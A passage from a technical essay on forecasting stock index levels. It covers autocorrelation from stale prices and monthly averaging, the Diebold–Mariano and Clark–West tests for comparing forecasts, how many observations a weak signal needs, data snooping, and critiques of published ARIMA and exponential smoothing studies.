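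(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.11

An ARIMA(0,1,1) model fitted to this index has θ = 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If today's error was 45 points, the model forecasts 5,045 + 0.11 × 45 = 5,050, the correct expected level. Its squared error is 1.2% lower than that of the last-value forecast. Simple exponential smoothing limits α to at most 1, so it forecasts 5,045.

The ARIMA forecast is more accurate, but traders cannot profit from it. The last 5 points come from shares whose owners have also seen the news and will not sell at yesterday's price. A futures contract on the index would already trade close to 5,050.

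Stale prices raise autocorrelation more in daily index returns than in weekly ones. Lo and MacKinlay model a market in which each stock has a fixed chance of not trading on any given day. If that chance is 10%, the daily autocorrelation is 0.10 and the weekly one is 0.021. Even a 50% chance gives a weekly autocorrelation of only 0.17, so stale prices alone cannot explain the 0.30 they found in weekly returns.

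Baltussen and colleagues checked for stale prices by skipping a day and correlating each return with the one two days before. For the 20 indices before 1999, the pooled correlation drops from 0.094 to −0.009. The drop is consistent with stale prices causing the daily autocorrelation, but slow reactions to news that last only a day would produce the same result. After 1999 the correlation is −0.029 with a skipped day and about the same without one.

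*The Bounce Has No Direction* attributes most of SPY's negative autocorrelation to stale prices in the 500 underlying stocks. But stale prices are usually expected to make an index's autocorrelation positive, as in the example above. SPY also trades at its own market price, which can change before the underlying stocks trade. The paper rules out another explanation, that trades alternate between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. That would require half the gap between those prices to be about 0.28%, while SPY's full gap is 0.01% to 0.03%. Temporary price pressure is a more plausible cause than stale prices.

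Futures and funds also have negative autocorrelation, so investors might be able to profit from it. Baltussen and colleagues calculate that betting against the previous few days' moves in all 20 indices had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.63 after March 1999. The strategy adjusts its positions daily, so trading costs could take much of the gain.

### Monthly averages

Averaging can create a much larger autocorrelation than stale prices can. Suppose the daily index is a random walk and a monthly series records the average of its daily closes. A jump on the last day of March hardly affects the March average, so nearly all of it appears in April's change. A jump in the middle of March affects both months' changes, which makes them correlated.

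With n trading days in a month, a step on day i raises that month's average by a share (n + 1 − i)/n of its size. The remaining (i − 1)/n appears in the next month's change. Adding up these shares over all days, with σ² now the variance of a daily step, gives

variance of the monthly change = σ² × (2n² + 1) / 3n

covariance of successive changes = σ² × (n² − 1) / 6n

ρ = (n² − 1) / (4n² + 2)

ρ is 0.235 for weekly averages of five days and 0.249 for averages of 21 trading days, and it approaches 0.25 as n grows. The result comes from Working's *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (1960).

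In an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, ρ = θ/(1 + θ²), so a correlation of 0.249 requires θ = 0.267. The model's squared error is 1/(1 + θ²) of the last monthly average's, or about 7% lower. Simple exponential smoothing would need α = 1.27 to match it. At its limit of 1, it repeats the last average. For an index with typical daily moves of 50 points, the expected errors one month ahead are:

| Forecast of next month's average | RMSE (points) | Squared error relative to the last average |
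|---|---|---|
| Last monthly average | 187 | 100% |
| Simple exponential smoothing, α = 1 | 187 | 100% |
| ARIMA(0,1,1), θ = 0.267 | 181 | 93% |
| Last daily close | 137 | 54% |

ARIMA forecasts monthly averages of the index better than the last average or exponential smoothing does, although the daily index is unpredictable. It does better only because a monthly average doesn't show where the index ended the month. When the average has risen, the index probably ended the month above it, and a positive θ partly corrects for this. The last daily close gives the exact level. Kunst and Franses study the same problem for annual totals of a random walk and find that the best forecast from annual data is only slightly better than the last annual total, and typically much worse than a forecast that uses the finer data.

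Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, argue that the last daily value should therefore be the benchmark for forecasts of averages. Their formula gives the 46% reduction in the table, which shrinks to 12% at three months and 1% at two years. With actual oil prices, the last close lowered the squared error one month ahead by 40%. Several models beat the last monthly average but not the last close, though forecasts from futures prices beat both at long horizons. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025) also finds that the last monthly average is a much worse benchmark than the month-end value, which casts doubt on earlier results based on it. Exchange rates in many countries were still predictable, so averaging does not explain every finding of predictability.

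Averaging also inflates directional accuracy. For a random walk with 21 trading days a month, comparing the month's last close with its average correctly predicts whether next month's average will be higher or lower about 74% of the time. Benmoussa and colleagues found more than 70% for oil. These hit rates yield no profit because nobody can buy today at last month's average price, whereas hit rates this high would normally imply very large profits.

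Several public stock series consist of monthly averages. Robert Shiller's S&P data, which begin in 1871, use averages of daily closes for recent decades, and the OECD's monthly share price indices are normally averages too. According to the St. Louis Fed's *How are Missing Values Treated*, its FRED database can convert daily data to a lower frequency by averaging, summing or taking the last value, so two people can download different monthly versions of the same index. Comparing one month's value with that month's last daily close shows whether a series uses averages or closing values. An autocorrelation of about 0.25 in monthly changes is another strong sign of averaging. Monthly changes in the S&P 500 closing values that Nau studied had no significant autocorrelation.

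### Negative autocorrelation

When returns have negative autocorrelation, simple exponential smoothing can do as well as ARIMA. For the S&P 500 after March 1999, ρ = −0.076 gives θ = −0.076 and α = 0.924, well within the usual limits. If the index falls 100 points below its forecast of 5,000, both methods forecast a partial recovery from 4,900 to about 4,908. The best parameters for each kind of data give:

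| Data | ρ | Best θ | Best α | Gain in squared error, ARIMA(0,1,1) | Gain, simple exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily, 1951 to March 1999 | 0.103 | 0.104 | 1.104 | 1.1% | 0% |
| S&P 500, daily, March 1999 to 2016 | −0.076 | −0.076 | 0.924 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Random walk, daily closes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Random walk, monthly averages | 0.249 | 0.267 | 1.267 | 6.6% | 0% |

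These gains are relative to a forecast that repeats the last value in the same series. They assume that ρ is known and that only successive changes are correlated. A real difference between the two models should therefore appear mainly when ρ is positive, as in older daily data, indices of thinly traded stocks, and averages. We should expect almost no difference in recent daily data for a major index.

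ARIMA could still gain from reversals that take more than a day. Lewellen estimates that in 2000–2019, 16% to 19% of a daily move in the S&P 500 reversed over the next 5 to 10 days, but only about 5% on the first day. ARIMA(0,1,1) and simple exponential smoothing place the whole expected reversal on the first day. If the remaining 12% or so is spread evenly over nine days, the return on each of those days has a correlation of about −0.013 with the original move, and together these correlations explain about 0.16% of the variance. Estimating nine extra coefficients from 1,000 days would add about 0.9% to the squared error. An ARIMA(1,1,1) model can describe a slow reversal with one extra parameter, but estimating it would still add about 0.1%.

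Autocorrelation also varies with market conditions. In *A Century of Market Reversals*, Bogousslavsky, LeBaron and Pontiff (2023) study the Dow Jones index from 1933 to 2022 and find lower autocorrelation when volatility is high and after the market falls. They argue that traders who buy from sellers in a hurry demand a larger expected rebound when holding stocks is riskier. This pattern may also explain why *The Bounce Has No Direction* finds negative autocorrelation in SPY's daily returns but no significant reversal in their signs (p = 0.11). Reversals may follow mostly large moves, which a sign test counts no more heavily than small ones. This is more likely than the paper's conclusion that the negative autocorrelation comes entirely from the size of returns, because if the direction of each move were random regardless of earlier returns, the products of successive returns would average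 zero, however predictable their sizes.

A single ARIMA model fitted to all days misses changes in autocorrelation. *Forecasting Stock Market Prices* (Granger, 1993) describes a result for New York in which a fifth of one day's return carried over to the next, but only when recent volatility was in its lowest fifth. By the time of Granger's lecture, there was evidence that this pattern had disappeared.

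Relying on an old autocorrelation estimate can be worse than ignoring autocorrelation. If a forecaster had estimated ρ = 0.103 from S&P 500 data before March 1999 and kept using it afterwards, when the true value was −0.076, the squared error would have been 2.6% higher than that of the last-value forecast. Simple exponential smoothing would have matched the last-value forecast, because the same old data would have held α at 1.

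## How much data it takes to tell two forecasts apart

Enough test data should show whether a model beats the last-value forecast only by luck. The signals in index returns are so weak that this takes years of daily data or decades of monthly data.

Suppose model A has a MAPE of 0.79%, model B has a MAPE of 0.81%, and their forecasts usually lie about 0.2% apart. On a typical day, their percentage errors then differ by up to 0.2 points, sometimes in A's favor and sometimes in B's, so the daily difference in error has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Over 250 days, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√250, or 0.013 points. The observed difference of 0.02 points is 1.6 standard errors from zero, which could easily be luck. The same difference over 1,000 days would be 3.2 standard errors from zero.

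### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano turned this reasoning into a general test in 1995. The first step is to choose a loss L, such as the squared or absolute error, and calculate the loss differential for each date in the test period:

d(t) = L(e₁(t)) − L(e₂(t))

A positive value means that the second forecast was better on that date. The second step is to average the n loss differentials, and the third is to divide this average by its standard error. For one-day forecasts, if s is the standard deviation of the loss differentials,

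DM = average of d / (s/√n)

If the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, DM is approximately standard normal in a large sample, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The test's assumptions apply only to the loss differentials, so the two models' errors may be correlated with each other or have extreme values.

Suppose an index at 5,000 closes at 5,050, 5,020 and 5,060. Simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.9 and a starting level of 5,000 competes with the last-value forecast:

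| Day | Index level | Last-value error | Smoothing error | Loss differential (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,050 | +50 | +50 | 0 |
| 2 | 5,020 | −30 | −25 | 275 |
| 3 | 5,060 | +40 | +37.5 | 193.75 |

The average loss differential is 156 and its standard error is 67, so DM is 2.35. Three days would seem to be enough to show that smoothing is better, which is absurd. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, published the correction that most researchers now use. For forecasts h periods ahead, it multiplies DM by

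√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and takes the critical value from a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, the statistic falls to 1.92 and the critical value rises from 1.96 to 4.30. With 250 one-day forecasts, the correction lowers the statistic by only 0.2%.

### Overlapping horizons

Forecasts made on successive days for 20 days ahead share 19 of those 20 days, so their errors are highly correlated. The standard error has to allow for this. Errors of optimal forecasts made h or more days apart share no days, so Diebold and Mariano replace s² with

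γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₍h−1₎)

where γ₀ is the variance of the loss differentials and γⱼ is their covariance with the loss differentials j days earlier.

The adjustment is large when comparing a flat forecast with a sloping one. The forecasts differ by a constant, so the loss differential moves one-for-one with the h-day return, and its correlation with the value j days earlier is (h − j)/h. The sum above then equals h × γ₀. At 20 days, ignoring the overlap makes the standard error too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. A test with 250 overlapping forecasts contains about as much information as one with 12 or 13 non-overlapping forecasts.

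The estimated sum can also turn out negative, which leaves no standard error to divide by. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that for forecasts six periods ahead this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes any difference between the models significant. An always-positive variance estimator proposed by Coroneo and Iacone worked best in the simulations. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse also note that changing volatility adds further correlation to the loss differentials, so h − 1 terms may be too few for stock returns.

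### When one model contains the other

The last-value forecast is nested in both ARIMA(0,1,1) and simple exponential smoothing, meaning that each reduces to it at one parameter value. The Diebold–Mariano test is misleading in this case.

Suppose the index is a random walk. The fitted θ will not be exactly zero, so the ARIMA forecasts stray from the last value. Let r be the actual return and r̂ the model's forecast of it. The loss differential in favour of the model is

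d = r² − (r − r̂)² = 2r × r̂ − r̂²

The first term averages zero because r is unpredictable, and the second is always negative, so the test statistic is centred below zero, and a longer test period pushes it further down. In *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, Clark and West (2004) ran a simulation with 120 months of training data and 144 months of test data. The no-change forecast had the lower squared error 90% of the time, although the larger model would have been equally accurate with its true parameters. They conclude that a lower error for the smaller model is not, by itself, evidence against predictability.

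A second problem is that the ARIMA forecasts approach the last value as the training sample grows. The loss differentials and their standard deviation both shrink towards zero, and their ratio is no longer normally distributed. For this reason, Estima, which publishes a software version of the test, warns users that the test does not apply to nested forecasts.

The repair is to add back the squared distance between the two forecasts, which is the part of the larger model's error that comes from estimation noise. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, define

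adjusted differential = e₁² − [e₂² − (forecast 1 − forecast 2)²]

where model 1 is the smaller one. They divide the average by its standard error and call the larger model better at the 10% level if the result exceeds 1.282, or at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.645. The test is one-sided because, with its true parameters, the larger model can't be worse than the smaller one. When the smaller model is the last-value forecast, the adjusted differential simplifies to

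r² − (r − r̂)² + r̂² = 2r × r̂

The Clark–West test therefore checks whether the forecast return times the actual return is positive on average. Up to a constant factor, this product is what a trader would earn before costs by holding a position proportional to the forecast.

Across 48 simulated settings in the 2006 paper, the unadjusted test at the 10% level typically rejected a true null hypothesis less than 1% of the time. The adjusted test typically did so 8% of the time, close to the intended 10%.

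Neither ARIMA(1,1,0) nor simple exponential smoothing is a special case of the other, so the ordinary test can compare them. But both include the last-value forecast as a special case. If the index is a random walk, the two forecasts differ only because of estimation noise, and the comparison has the same problem as before: with long training samples, the difference in their losses shrinks toward zero.

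### How many observations a weak signal needs

Suppose the return is a predictable part x plus an unpredictable part ε, and that the model forecasts x exactly. If returns have variance σ², then x has variance R² × σ². Putting r = x + ε and r̂ = x into the two formulas gives

Diebold–Mariano: d = x² + 2x × ε, with average R²σ²

Clark–West: 2r × r̂ = 2x² + 2x × ε, with average 2R²σ²

When R² is small, nearly all the variation in both comes from the term 2x × ε, whose standard deviation is 2σ² × √R². The expected statistics for n observations are then

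Diebold–Mariano: √(n × R²) / 2

Clark–West: √(n × R²)

Setting these equal to 2 gives n = 16/R² for Diebold–Mariano and n = 4/R² for Clark–West. With 250 trading days in a year, that means:

| R² | Diebold–Mariano: observations | Years if daily | Years if monthly | Clark–West: observations | Years if daily | Years if monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6,400 | 26 | 533 | 1,600 | 6.4 | 133 |
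| 0.5% | 3,200 | 13 | 267 | 800 | 3.2 | 67 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6.4 | 133 | 400 | 1.6 | 33 |

When the expected statistic is 2, the result is significant only about 64% of the time, because the actual statistic varies around 2 with a standard deviation of about 1 and must exceed 1.645. Raising this to 80% requires a sample about 1.5 times as large.

Telling two forecasts apart takes even more observations with real daily returns, because volatile days cluster and make the products of successive returns more variable. After March 1999, the S&P 500's daily returns had an autocorrelation of −0.076. Over almost 18 years of daily data, a forecaster who had known this in advance would have had a Clark–West statistic of about 3.3, rather than the 5 that constant volatility would imply, and a Diebold–Mariano statistic of about 1.7.

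The same arithmetic applies to two models with no skill. When the index moves 50 points a day, the forecast from simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.9 is typically 5 points from the last value, and the forecast from ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = −0.04 is typically 2 points from it. On a random walk, the expected difference in squared error is 25 − 4 = 21. Both forecasts fall on the same side of the last value, so they are about 3 points apart, and the loss differential has a standard deviation of 2 × 50 × 3 = 300. The expected Diebold–Mariano statistic reaches 2 after about 800 days, and that result would show only that ARIMA stayed closer to the last value.

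### Test windows of a few weeks

Some comparisons of index forecasts use test windows of only 8 to 40 days. For a correctly known signal with an R² of 0.5%, windows of different lengths give:

| One-day forecasts in the test | Expected Diebold–Mariano statistic | Expected Clark–West statistic | Chance that the last-value forecast has the lower squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 46% |
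| 40 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 41% |
| 250 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 29% |
| 3,200 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2% |

In a 40-day test, a model with a real and valuable signal is less accurate than the last-value forecast about four times in ten. Over eight days, even a perfect forecast would beat the last-value forecast's average squared error by only about two standard errors, because squared returns vary so much from day to day.

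Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. When two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none over time, one model's squared error must be 41% larger than the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level with 20 observations, 27% larger with 40 and 12% larger with 160. Ashley concludes that test periods much shorter than 40 observations are unlikely to be adequate, and that detecting a 20% cut in squared error typically takes more than 100. The errors of ARIMA and the last-value forecast on an index usually have a correlation above 0.99, so smaller gaps can be significant, but the expected gaps are also far below 20%.

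A single extreme day, such as a market crash, can also make the difference between two forecasts look significant in a short window of, say, 40 days. Ashley describes two models of US wheat consumption, one of which had a 19% lower squared error over 16 quarters. The improvement looked highly significant, but both error series contained an extreme outlier in the same quarter. Without that quarter, the improvement was 15% and no longer significant at the 5% level.

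A fixed origin makes the problem worse. If all 40 forecasts start from the same date, their errors accumulate the same daily moves, so the errors at 39 and 40 days have a correlation of 0.99. The study effectively has data on only one path of the index. If the true drift is 0.05% a day and daily volatility is 1%, a sloping forecast with exactly the right drift will still have a higher squared error than the flat forecast in about 44% of 40-day windows. Even with a rolling origin, comparing 40-day forecasts requires data that cover many 40-day periods.

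### The cost of estimating parameters

The sample sizes above assume that the forecaster knows the signal exactly. In practice the model has to estimate it from T training observations, and each fitted parameter adds about σ²/T to the expected squared error. Adding a parameter therefore lowers the expected error only if it explains more than 1/T of the variance. According to Clark and West (2004), fitting an average to a series whose true average is zero adds about 10% to the squared error with 10 observations and 1% with 100.

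With an average daily return of 0.03% and a volatility of 1%, including the true drift in a forecast reduces expected squared error by 0.09%, but estimating the drift from one year of data adds 0.4%. Estimating it therefore improves the forecast on average only with more than about 1,100 days of data.

The break-even point is the same at every horizon. Over h days, error in the estimated drift adds h²σ²/T to the drift forecast's squared error, and ignoring the drift adds h²μ² to the last-value forecast's, where μ is the average return. The h² cancels when the two are compared. Weba (2024), in *Investment strategies based on forecasts are (almost) useless*, proves that for prices following a random walk in continuous time, with or without sudden jumps, the forecast from the estimated drift is worse than the last value if and only if the training period is shorter than (volatility/drift)².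 The horizon does affect the size of the gap between the two errors. At 20 days, a drift estimated from 250 days of data raises the squared error by 8% relative to the unavoidable minimum, while ignoring the drift raises it by 1.8%.

Weba also shows that the best unbiased estimate of the drift uses only the first and last prices. Its precision therefore depends only on the length of the period, so daily data are no better than monthly data. Shrinking the estimated drift towards zero would improve the forecast. The correct multiplier in this example is T/(T + 1,111), or 0.18 with 250 days of data, but it depends on the true drift, which nobody knows.

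Estimation also means that more test data are needed to detect a signal. If one parameter is estimated from T observations, the average loss differential falls from R²σ² to (R² − 1/T)σ², while its variance grows in proportion to R² + 1/T. For R² = 0.5%, an expected statistic of 2 then needs:

| Training data | Test days, Diebold–Mariano | Test days, Clark–West |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter known exactly | 3,200 | 800 |
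| 1,000 days | 6,000 | 960 |
| 250 days | 144,000 | 1,440 |
| 200 days or fewer | Never | 1,600 or more |

In the last row the signal is real, but the model estimates it too poorly to forecast better than the last value. The Diebold–Mariano test will therefore not favour the model on average, while the Clark–West test can still detect the signal. A significant Clark–West statistic is evidence that returns are predictable, but the model may still forecast worse than the last value. A study should therefore report the squared errors next to the test.

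Clark and West (2006) simulated data resembling monthly S&P 500 returns, with 120 months for training and 360 for testing. At the 10% level, the adjusted test detected the predictability 19% of the time and the unadjusted test 3% of the time. The paper reports an R² of about 5%, but the parameters it lists imply about 0.17%, which fits these low detection rates much better. The 2004 paper also simulated a stronger signal modelled on exchange rates. In that simulation, extending the test period from 144 to 240 months raised the adjusted test's detection rate from 48% to 61% but left the unadjusted test's rate at about 9%.

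Estimation noise can also add well over 1/T per parameter to the squared error. When Clark and West forecast actual S&P 500 returns from the ratio of dividends to prices, the noise was 3% to 4% of the squared error with training samples that started at 120 months, where 1/T is 0.8%. A likely reason is that the ratio moves slowly, so it is often far from its average in the training data, where an error in its coefficient changes the forecast most.

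### Reporting the best of many results

The critical values of 1.645 and 1.96 apply to one comparison that the researcher chose in advance. If a researcher instead tries 20 models with no skill, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The best of 100 such models will have a statistic of about 2.5 on average. Testing a single model on five indices over four periods also makes 20 comparisons. Different ARIMA orders fitted to the same index tend to produce almost identical forecasts, so trying 20 of them inflates the best result less than trying 20 unrelated models would.

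*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) defines data snooping as using the same data more than once for inference or model selection. This is almost unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study. For example, there is only one record of the S&P 500 during the 2008 crisis, and every researcher who tests a model on it knows roughly what happened.

White's Reality Check tests the best model while accounting for all the others the researcher tried. The researcher first calculates each model's average loss differential against a benchmark, such as the last-value forecast, and records the largest. The researcher then creates many artificial test periods by resampling blocks of days from the actual period, using the same days for every model to preserve the correlations between models. In each artificial period, the researcher subtracts each model's original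 average from its new one, so that no model has a true advantage, and records the largest result. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which this result exceeds the largest average from the actual period. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, applied the method to 100 years of daily data on the Dow Jones index. They expanded an earlier study's 26 trading rules to a much broader set, because a fair test has to include the rules that other people tried and discarded. According to Hansen and Timmermann (2015), a later method by Romano and Wolf tests a range of models instead of only the best one.

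The choice of date separating training data from test data can also produce a significant result. Hansen and Timmermann (2011), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, show that choosing this date after seeing the results can raise the rejection rate of a conventional test at the nominal 5% level above 15%. In a 2012 version, they add that false rejections are most likely when the test period is short. Rolling the origin does not remove this problem, because the researcher still chooses where the test begins.

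Testing on later data is still useful. *Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?* (Clark, 2000) finds in simulations that comparing forecasts this way can help prevent the overfitting that comes from searching over models. The protection weakens each time the researcher reuses the same test period to choose another model.

### Why an insignificant difference does not prove equality

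Suppose an index typically moves 50 points a day, and a model whose forecasts typically lie 5 points from the last value has the same average squared error as the last-value forecast over 250 days. The average difference in squared error then has a standard error of about 32 squared points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −62 to +62, or about 2.5% of the squared error either way. The test therefore cannot rule out a 2.5% gain, which would be very valuable to a trader, or a 2.5% loss, which would make the model clearly worse than the last-value forecast.

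The test is also less reliable when the more accurate model changes during the test period. If ARIMA is more accurate in calm months and smoothing in turbulent ones, the average loss differential shifts over time. The usual standard error counts these shifts as noise and becomes too large. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that in large samples the standard test then almost never rejects a true null hypothesis and can miss real differences. They measure the noise around a local average instead, which restores the intended rejection rate. Even with this correction, the conclusion applies only to the test period, because two forecasts that are equally accurate on average over one decade can differ clearly over the next.

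## Published comparisons on index levels

Most published comparisons of ARIMA and exponential smoothing on stock prices report that one model is more accurate, but which one varies from study to study. The differences in error are usually small, and a few turbulent weeks or a different software package can reverse them. Most of these studies lack a correctly calculated last-value forecast for comparison, so they can show that one model had a smaller error than the other in one test, but not that either was useful.

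### ARIMA against exponential smoothing

The most careful direct comparison uses individual shares instead of an index. Funde and Damani (2023), in *Comparison of ARIMA and Exponential Smoothing Models in Prediction of Stock Prices*, took 15 banking, pharmaceutical and technology companies from India's Nifty 50 index and forecast each share price one day ahead. They fitted both models to 1,239 days of data, then rolled the origin through 39 days in April and May 2021 and re-estimated the models every day. Five of their 15 shares show the range of results:

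| Share | RMSE, ARIMA | RMSE, smoothing | MAPE, ARIMA | MAPE, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis Bank | 0.0205 | 0.0205 | 0.2483% | 0.2484% |
| HDFC Bank | 0.0178 | 0.0185 | 0.1902% | 0.1982% |
| IndusInd Bank | 0.0286 | 0.0292 | 0.2931% | 0.3196% |
| Dr. Reddy's | 0.0172 | 0.0172 | 0.1478% | 0.1478% |
| TCS | 0.0137 | 0.0135 | 0.1222% | 0.1210% |

For 13 of the 15 shares, the two models' RMSEs are within 0.0002 of each other, as we would expect if both forecast something close to the last value.

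Funde and Damani report that ARIMA and exponential smoothing tied on nine of 15 shares. Their abstract gives ARIMA six wins and exponential smoothing one, which would make 16 shares. Their conclusion names five shares on which ARIMA did better, which gives the correct total of 15. Five wins to one is weak evidence that ARIMA is more accurate. If the models were equally likely to win each of the six untied shares, and the results were independent, one model would win at least five about 22% of the time. Shares in the same market also move together, so these six results contain less information than six independent ones.

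The MAPEs in the table are far too small to be percentage errors in share prices. Funde and Damani fitted the models to the logarithms of the prices, so Axis Bank's RMSE of 0.0205 means a typical error of about 2% a day. By the 0.8 rule, the MAPE should be about 1.64%, but they report 0.248%, which is 6.6 times smaller. Axis Bank traded at around 700 rupees at the time, and the natural logarithm of 700 is 6.55. The reported figure is therefore almost certainly the error in the log price as a percentage of the log price, a percentage that depends on the currency unit.

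The mistake barely affects the ranking of the two models on a single share, because the log price hardly changes over 39 days, but it distorts comparisons between shares. Dr. Reddy's has a larger RMSE than Cipla, another drug company (0.0172 against 0.0167), but a smaller MAPE (0.148% against 0.181%), because its share price is several times higher. The mistake also makes the forecasts look more useful than they are. Funde and Damani conclude that investors could use ARIMA to time their trades with a fair degree of precision, but a typical error of 2% is about as large as the daily move of such a share.

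ARIMA won more clearly on Hong Kong's Hang Seng index. Sucipto, Sulandari and Susanti (2025), in *Implementation of Cross-Validation on Hang Seng Index Forecasting*, used 105 weekly closes from January 2021 to December 2022, although their abstract calls the data daily. They fitted each model to 84 weeks of data, forecast up to five weeks ahead, moved the window forward by a week and repeated this until they had 21 origins. The competitor was Holt's method, which they ran with two functions in the R software, HoltWinters and ets. The MAPEs were:

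| Weeks ahead | Automatic ARIMA | Holt's method (HoltWinters) | Holt's method (ets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92% | 3.38% | 3.41% |
| 2 | 4.66% | 4.79% | 5.40% |
| 3 | 6.40% | 7.25% | 7.71% |
| 4 | 8.31% | 9.73% | 10.08% |
| 5 | 10.38% | 12.21% | 12.33% |

ARIMA has the lowest error at every horizon, but the choice of software sometimes affects the error more than the choice of model. At two weeks, the errors of Holt's method fitted with HoltWinters and with ets differ by 0.61 percentage points, more than four times ARIMA's lead over the better of the two. In the first window, HoltWinters estimated the trend parameter β at 0.1423, while ets estimated it at 0.0001 from the same data.

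ARIMA's lead at longer horizons is probably partly due to its gentler slope. The index fell by 14.1% in 2021 and 15.5% in 2022, so all three models began the test with a downward trend. In the first window, with the index near 20,000, HoltWinters forecast a fall of 124 points a week, ets 104 and ARIMA 59. During the test, which ran from August to December 2022, the index dropped below 15,000 by the end of October and then recovered to almost 20,000 by the end of the year. With β at 0.14, Holt's method steepens its slope as the index falls, so it would still have been forecasting large declines when the recovery began.

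The growth in errors also suggests that the result reflects one fall and one recovery. For a random walk, the typical error at five weeks is √5, or about 2.2, times the error at one week. Here the ratio is about 3.6 for all three models, which happens when the index moves in the same direction for several weeks in a row. Only 17 of the 21 origins have data five weeks later, and because those forecasts overlap, they are equivalent to three or four independent observations.

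Sucipto and colleagues describe any MAPE below 10% as highly accurate. A last-value forecast would easily meet that standard for most stock indices a month ahead. They did not calculate that forecast's error on the Hang Seng, so their study shows only that automatic ARIMA had smaller errors than Holt's method during those five months. It gives little evidence about simple exponential smoothing, which has no trend and was not tested.

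Simple exponential smoothing forecast the S&P 500 more accurately than ARIMA in one comparison. The models were fitted to closing levels from 3 January 2022 to 30 June 2023 and tested on only eight trading days, from 3 to 13 July 2023. ETS(A,N,N), the statistical model behind simple smoothing, had an RMSE of 54.85 points and an MAE of 42.28. *Integrating Gaussian Processes and Adaptive Boosting for Complex Time Series Forecasting* (Huang, 2025) uses these figures as a benchmark for newer methods.

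The RMSE of 54.85 is large for those eight days. The index closed at 4,450 on 30 June and stayed between 4,399 and 4,510 throughout the test. A flat forecast of 4,450 would have had an RMSE of about 35 points, and a last-value forecast updated daily about 25. The reported figure is much closer to the typical daily move during the training period, roughly 55 points, which included the volatile market of 2022, so it is probably the error on the training data. If so, smoothing's lead shows only that it fitted that data slightly better. If the error does come from the eight test days, the sample is far too small to rank the models.

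### Smoothing against geometric Brownian motion

Simple exponential smoothing also won against geometric Brownian motion, which is a random walk in the logarithm of the price. Financial models often use it to simulate how a price might move:

S(t) = S(0) × exp((μ − σ²/2)t + σε)

Here S(0) is the starting level, μ the drift, σ the volatility and ε a random number that represents news. Leaving out ε gives the single best forecast, which is the last value plus a small drift. *Performance of geometric Brownian motion (GBM) with various volatility measurement models* (Shah and Ariffin, 2025) instead describes drawing ε with Excel's random number function, so each forecast is one possible outcome rather than the average outcome.

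Adding random numbers to a forecast makes it worse. If a one-day forecast includes a random draw as volatile as the index, the draw adds its own variance to that of the real move, so the expected squared error doubles. Shah and Ariffin tested the method on Malaysia's KLCI index and the MSCI All Country World Index, with data from August 2023 to May 2024 and four ways of estimating volatility:

| Forecast | KLCI: volatility | KLCI: mean squared error | MSCI: volatility | MSCI: mean squared error |
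|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing | – | 43.10 | – | 21.11 |
| Brownian motion, high-low-close | 0.0249 | 45.53 | 0.0370 | 22.10 |
| Brownian motion, log | 0.0303 | 46.19 | 0.0448 | 22.40 |
| Brownian motion, highs and lows | 0.0386 | 47.37 | 0.0572 | 22.96 |
| Brownian motion, simple | 1.1060 | 1,964.03 | 1.1087 | 469.13 |

In the first three versions, the errors were 5% to 10% above those of smoothing, rather than double. One reason is that the volatilities appear to be too low. Smoothing's RMSE on the KLCI is 6.6 points at an index level of about 1,500, which is 0.44% a day or about 7% a year. The log formula gives an annual figure of 3.03%, which is too small by a factor of 2.3. That is the ratio between natural and base-10 logarithms, so the spreadsheet probably used base-10 logarithms instead of natural ones. Random draws of that size add at most about a fifth of the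 index's variance.

On both indices, the higher the assumed volatility, the larger the forecast error. Shah and Ariffin conclude that the high-low-close formula is the most suitable measure of volatility, but a lower volatility keeps the forecast closer to the last value, and that alone would produce this ranking. Setting volatility to zero would probably have reduced the error further.

The fourth version fails for a different reason. On the KLCI its mean absolute error is 43.8 points and its RMSE is 44.3. The two measures are this close only when the error is nearly the same size every day, so most of it must be a constant shift of about 44 points. The σ²/2 term in the formula is a likely cause, because it is large at the assumed volatility of 111% a year. Shah and Ariffin still class this version as highly accurate because its MAPE of 2.92% is below 10%.

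Smoothing's better result therefore provides little evidence about the random walk as a forecasting model. A fair test would have compared smoothing with a forecast equal to the last observed value, with or without drift, and with no random draws.

### Benchmarks that hide or exaggerate a model's skill

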